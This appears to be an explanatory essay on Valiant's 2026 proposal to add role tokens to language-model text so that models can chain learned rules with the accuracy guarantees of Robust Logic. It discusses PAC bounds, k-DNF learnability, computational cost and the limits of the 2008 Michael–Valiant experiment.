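Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies the proofs to a considerably higher standard than mathematicians normally demand of a journal article. Claude's proof also passed three independently written checking programs, according to miho (2026) in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

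A checker can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long argument correctly, even if the model itself becomes no more reliable. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 99%, independently of the others. The probability that it completes a 1,000-step argument without error is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker examines every step and the model retries each step that fails, the model will need only about 1,010 tries at single steps to finish a correct argument.

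### Ability without a guarantee

This is close to the position Valiant took in May 2026. He holds that the principles of machine learning explain why we can trust a language model to write fluently, but that nothing comparable justifies trusting what it says. Next-token prediction favors likely text, which can be false. He grants that the outputs often make sense and appear consistent with correct reasoning, but says they do not do so reliably.

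The best-known symptom is hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. In the abstract of a talk on 15 May, on ACM EIGTRUST's *Webinar Speakers* page, Valiant says that people can detect and correct such errors when they have another way to verify the output. When nobody does this check, he says, hallucinations are so common that he wonders how trustworthy outputs are in general. Lean provides a way to verify the VP ≠ VNP proofs, but there is no equivalent for a chatbot's advice on whether to take a job.

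Experts can partly substitute for a checker by grading a random sample of a model's answers to one kind of question. If 90 out of 90 are right, the error rate on such questions is very probably 5% or less, by the same calculation as for a taught rule. This is a principled reason for trust, based on the same statistics as PAC learning. Valiant anticipates a similar approach, writing that with enough effort one can assemble a training set for any specific task, but that this appears to work for only one task at a time, and there is no end of tasks. A sample of past questions is also least informative about an unfamiliar one, and he points out that reasoning matters most in novel situations.

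Valiant's argument is therefore a good one against relying on unchecked output, but it doesn't show that language models can't chain. The two-fact experiments and the proofs show that they can, and he concedes this in his remark about Aristotle. The evidence supports the view that they chain without a guarantee. Whether they can be instructed depends on which system one tests. A current model can apply a new rule within a conversation, but after being told the rule once, it needs notes or further training to retain it afterwards.

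Valiant could defend the 2024 verdict by making a guarantee part of the third requirement, which he models on a system of reasoning with provable guarantees. If this requires a proof, however, nobody has yet shown that people are educable either. Valiant only infers that human chaining has some principle behind it, because humans do it reliably enough. If reliable performance is sufficient evidence for humans, it should count for machines too, and the question becomes how reliable a model has to be.

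## What Valiant proposes to add to language models

Valiant's standard for reliable chaining is Robust Logic, which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a conclusion based on the accuracy of the rules used to reach it. In May 2026 he proposed building part of this system into language models by adding tokens to their text that state who did what to whom. He proved that text with these tokens can express certain rules in a form that machines can learn. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding the tokens makes a real language model more reliable.

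### Scenes, rules and updates

A scene in the Mind's Eye is a list of objects and the facts about them. In Valiant's example, a text mentions Bob, Joe and Sue, and it states that Bob insulted Joe and that Sue likes Joe. With x for Bob, y for Joe and z for Sue, the scene is:

Bob(x) & Joe(y) & Sue(z) & Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y)

Suppose the system has learned that if x insulted someone whom z likes, then z takes revenge on x. In one update, it looks for objects in the scene that fit the rule, finds Bob, Joe and Sue, and adds Revenges(z, x), where z is Sue and x is Bob. Another rule can then use this new fact. If the system has also learned that people avoid anyone who took revenge on them, it can add that Bob avoids Sue. Neither rule on its own could have produced this conclusion from the original text.

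In ordinary logic, an if-then rule only has to be right when its condition holds, so the revenge rule could be true even if most revenge had other causes. PAC learning also counts it as an error when the rule misses a case of revenge. A rule in Robust Logic is therefore an approximate equivalence between several alternative conditions, such as "x did something bad to someone z likes", and a result, here "z takes revenge on x". Any learning algorithm may supply the conditions. In his 2019 lecture at the University of Oxford, Valiant imagined a mind with tens of thousands of such predictors, perhaps one for each word in the dictionary.

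Valiant designed Robust Logic to avoid the brittleness of earlier AI programs, which reasoned with handwritten rules. In one old puzzle, a program with the rules "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists" derives a contradiction about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Robust Logic tolerates the contradiction, and if the case matters, the system can learn that Nixon is an exception. In another puzzle, people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that it flies, but change their minds when they hear that it is a penguin. Robust Logic learns from scenes that may leave most facts unspecified. A speaker who mentions a bird without saying that it is a penguin is probably not talking about a penguin, so "it flies" is a good prediction until someone supplies the missing fact.

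### How accuracy falls along a chain

Suppose two rules are each right in 90 of every 100 scenes. A conclusion that depends on both can be wrong only where at least one rule is wrong, which is at most 10 + 10 = 20 scenes, so it is at least 80% accurate. With ten such rules, the errors could add up to 10 × 10 = 100 scenes, so the bound no longer guarantees any accuracy.

Juba (2012) showed in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* that the same addition works for any valid deduction. Juba also proved that no better general bound exists, because each rule might fail in different scenes. The definition doesn't require the errors to be independent. If they were, ten rules would all be right in about 35% of scenes (0.9^10).

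Longer chains therefore require more accurate rules. Ten rules that are each 99% accurate give a conclusion that is at least 90% accurate. By the PAC formula, learning a rule to 99% accuracy takes ten times as many examples as learning it to 90%, which is a large but feasible increase.

These percentages refer to whole scenes. In *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (2026), which relies on the same bound, the rule "every squirrel is grey" is 90% accurate if at least 90% of scenes contain no squirrel of another colour. If every scene had ten squirrels with independent colours, about 99% of all squirrels would have to be grey for the rule to be that accurate.

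A PAC guarantee covers only average accuracy, so a revenge rule that is 90% accurate overall could be wrong in every scene where someone's friend is insulted, if those scenes make up 10% of the total. Anyone who wants to rely on the rule's positive predictions should measure its accuracy in the scenes where it makes them.

The bound also depends on Valiant's stated assumption that the rules still hold for the scenes that updating produces. For example, the system may have learned, from stories that reported an act of revenge, that people avoid whoever took revenge on them. It now applies this rule to a scene in which it has only inferred the revenge. If writers tend to report dramatic revenge, while the inferred cases include many petty acts that don't lead anyone to avoid the person responsible, the rule's accuracy could fall below 90%, and the calculation would no longer apply.

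### Marking who did what to whom

Before 2026 Valiant doubted that such reasoning could cover every topic a language model can talk about. He told Mindscape that covering them all would probably be computationally prohibitive, and he expected the reasoning to arrive first in limited domains. One obstacle was the original encoding for Robust Logic, which can need a separate variable for every pair of words in a text. His new scheme, the Unary Relational Integracode, avoids the pairs by splitting each relation into roles. It is "unary" because each added token describes a single participant. For example, "insulted" becomes two tokens, Insulted¹ for the person who insults and Insulted² for the person insulted.

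A language analyser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences and the links between them, processes the text before the model does. It expands each original token into a block of h tokens, made up of the original and up to h − 1 role tokens. If Bob, Joe and Sue occur at positions i, j and m, the example becomes:

| Block | Original token | Tokens the analyser adds | Tokens the rule should predict |
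|---|---|---|---|
| i | Bob | Insulted¹ | Revenges² |
| j | Joe | Insulted², Likes² | |
| m | Sue | Likes¹ | Revenges¹ |

If the text mentions Joe once by name and once as "him", the analyser has to recognize that both words refer to the same person and put both role tokens together in at least one block. The recoded text is h times as long as the original, so with h = 5 a text of 100,000 tokens grows to 500,000.

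The system should predict Revenges¹ in Sue's block if block i contains Insulted¹, block j contains both Insulted² and Likes², and block m contains Likes¹. Bob and Joe could be anywhere in the text, so the full formula repeats these conditions for each possible pair of positions i and j and joins the groups with "or".

This is a formula in *k-disjunctive normal form*, or k-DNF, which consists of any number of groups joined by "or", where each group joins at most k conditions by "and". Here k is 4. Valiant showed in 1984 that k-DNF formulas are PAC learnable when k is fixed. A learner can treat every group of up to k conditions as a single condition and then use the same shortcut as for rules of the form "yes if any of these conditions holds".

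Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper generalizes the example to rules whose left-hand side offers alternative combinations of relations, where a combination may refer to "some person y" without naming the person. According to the proposition, a k-DNF formula over the recoded text predicts such a rule's conclusion correctly in every scene where no relation occurs more than once. The number k is found by adding up the participants in all the relations of each combination and taking the largest total. "Insulted" and "likes" have two participants each, so k is 4 in the example.

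A formula can be learnable in this sense and still be impractically large. A window of 100,000 tokens has ten billion pairs of positions for Bob and Joe. Valiant expects real formulas to be much smaller because linked words usually occur close together. If both names had to be within 50 tokens of Sue's, only about 10,000 pairs would remain. He says the nature of the formulas needed for real language is an open question.

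### When a relation occurs twice

Suppose the text adds that Joan likes Bill. Joan's block now contains Likes¹ and Bill's contains Likes². The formula checks whether Joan likes somebody, whether somebody likes Joe, and whether Bob insulted Joe. All three are true, so the formula predicts that Joan will take revenge on Bob. The recoding shows that Joan likes someone but not whom she likes.

Valiant replies that a real system would learn a different function from this formula. Its developers would have tested that function on real recoded text, and one that passed would not have the problem. As an extreme measure, the system could detect passages with repeated relations and make no relational predictions there.

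The first reply is reasonable, because the original words remain in the text and a learner could use them to connect Joan with Bill. But the learner would then have to work out who likes whom from raw text, which the recoding was supposed to do for it. The proof also doesn't cover this other function. Declining to predict would be safe, but the learner would have to decline often, since most stories contain more than one person who likes, tells or gives something. Another possible repair, which is not part of Valiant's proposal, is to number the relations so that Sue and Joe share one label and Joan and Bill share another. Each group would still have four conditions, but the formula would need a separate group for each combination of labels.

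### The expected gains

If a model learns the revenge rule during training, it can apply the rule within a single call (one run of the network to predict the next token). Valiant also wants the model to output role tokens along with its words, so that the next call receives them as input. He argues that current models lose what they have worked out about relations when a call ends.

He gives no evidence for this claim, and it is too strong. A transformer, the standard type of language model, normally keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens as it generates text and uses them to predict later ones. But its lower layers can't use what higher layers worked out at an earlier token unless the model wrote it down. This helps explain why writing down an intermediate name can help a model combine two facts. Role tokens could serve the same purpose in a standard format. Developers could then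 compare the predicted relations with correct ones on new text, measure how often each kind is right, and add up the errors along a chain. This would be easier than checking free-form chains of thought, and it is the most promising part of the proposal.

More speculatively, Valiant suggests that one group of layers could learn one rule and the next group another, so that a single call to the model would chain the two rules. He doesn't know whether training would produce this arrangement.

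He also writes that the recoding "must surely help" a model combine what it learns from one-time instruction with its other knowledge. In the abstract of his ACM EIGTRUST talk, he says the system could chain "learned or programmed rules", so a teacher could in principle write a rule directly into it. Marking roles more clearly might well help a model interpret an instruction it sees only once. But the recoding doesn't help the model retain the instruction after the conversation ends.

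### What it would cost

A standard transformer takes on the order of dN² + d²N operations to process a text of N tokens once, where each token is represented by d numerical values. The first term comes from attention, which compares every token with every other, and the second from the layers that process each token separately. The recoding multiplies the number of tokens by h and, because the vocabulary is larger, the number of values per token by g′. Valiant hopes that a simpler learner could process the recoded text in about g′hdN operations.

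With d = 4,000, N = 100,000 and g′ = h = 5, the comparison is as follows:

- The standard transformer on the original text needs 4 × 10^13 + 1.6 × 10^12, or about 4.2 × 10^13 operations.
- The simpler learner on the recoded text needs 5 × 5 × 4,000 × 100,000 = 10^10 operations, about 4,000 times fewer.
- A standard transformer on the recoded text needs about 5.2 × 10^15 operations, 125 times *more* than on the original.

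These formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratios are only rough. The whole saving comes from the simpler learner, which would need only 1/25 as much computation on the original text as on the recoded text. The recoding is therefore worthwhile only if it lets a simple learner do a job that would otherwise require a transformer. Valiant hopes it will, but has not tested this.

The analyser requires additional computation, which Valiant expects to be a small fraction of what the network uses. That is plausible for a simple grammar program, but not if an accurate analysis requires another large language model. Even if the analyser gets each of the four role tokens in the example right 95% of the time, it may get all four right in as few as 80% of cases. Valiant lists the accuracy the analyser would need among the open questions.

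### The 2008 experiment

The main experimental support is the study by Loizos Michael and Valiant in which a program guessed missing words. In his University of Oxford lecture, Valiant described this task as a partial substitute for Turing's test, because it draws on general knowledge and has a correct answer. He used headlines from an English-language Chinese newspaper to show how the difficulty can vary. In one, pet owners were lavishing attention on their "pooches", and a program could guess the missing word from the many sentences that contain both terms. In another, China had become a maritime power by buying up "seaport terminals" around the world, and he thought guessing the missing words probably took some reasoning.

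Michael and Valiant worked with text from the *Wall Street Journal* and learned from single sentences. For each of about 260 fairly common words, the program learned a predictor that added up weighted evidence and predicted the word if the total was high enough. One piece of evidence for "price" was that a bargain lowered the thing the missing word named. The baseline program used only the nearby words and their parts of speech. The researchers compared learning alone with learning followed by chaining. Chaining did much better for some target words, while for others any difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Valiant concluded that pure machine learning is "quite hard to improve on", because reasoning can introduce errors.

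The experiment shows that chaining learned rules can improve a simple learner. It is weak evidence about language models, which learn from far more text and use contexts much longer than a single sentence. The experiment also didn't use the Unary Relational Integracode. The 2026 paper contains no experiment, and Valiant acknowledges that his proposal needs "experimentation and empirical validation".

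### Structure by hand or from data

The history of AI is a good reason to doubt that the recoding will help. Large networks that learn from raw text have usually done better than systems with hand-built linguistic structure. Valiant concedes much of this. He describes the techniques behind language models as the winners of a decades-long competition and says the belief in applying general learning methods to raw data has some merit where data is practically unlimited.

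Networks may also form the necessary relations without help. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes how nine language models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, keep track of which things in a text belong together. To answer a question such as "Who likes Joe?", a model can use the position of the pair containing Joe. This works well near the beginning and end of a list of pairs but is unreliable in the middle. The models also use the other member of the pair, here Joe, and a direct internal pointer to the answer. Together, these methods let them retrieve the right item throughout the text.

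So current models already do some of what the role tokens are for. Valiant writes that a network may discover similar information internally. His scheme would still make the relations visible, which internal pointers don't do. But a network trained on recoded text could fail to use the role tokens or combine them wrongly, and Proposition 1 doesn't rule that out.

Valiant's main answer is that reasoning matters most in new situations, where there are few similar examples to learn from. This is a good argument for chaining, but it doesn't show that chaining requires hand-designed tokens, since current language models already chain without them.

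The soundness bound is also hardest to apply in new situations, because it assumes that scenes resemble those from which the system learned its rules. Valiant's model offers a partial solution. The Mind's Eye holds only a small, simplified sketch of a situation, which may be familiar even when the whole situation is new. For example, nobody has read about Aristotle's kitchen appliances, but people have met many cases of someone who died before an invention existed. But in the Oxford lecture, Valiant admitted that for general facts like these it is "not quite clear what the distribution is".

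In that lecture he also called for a really big experiment with new datasets that test reasoning across many subjects. To test the 2026 scheme, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on recoded text, using the same total computing budget for each and including the computation used by the analyser. They could then compare the models on questions that resemble nothing in the training data, including some about passages in which the same relation occurs several times.
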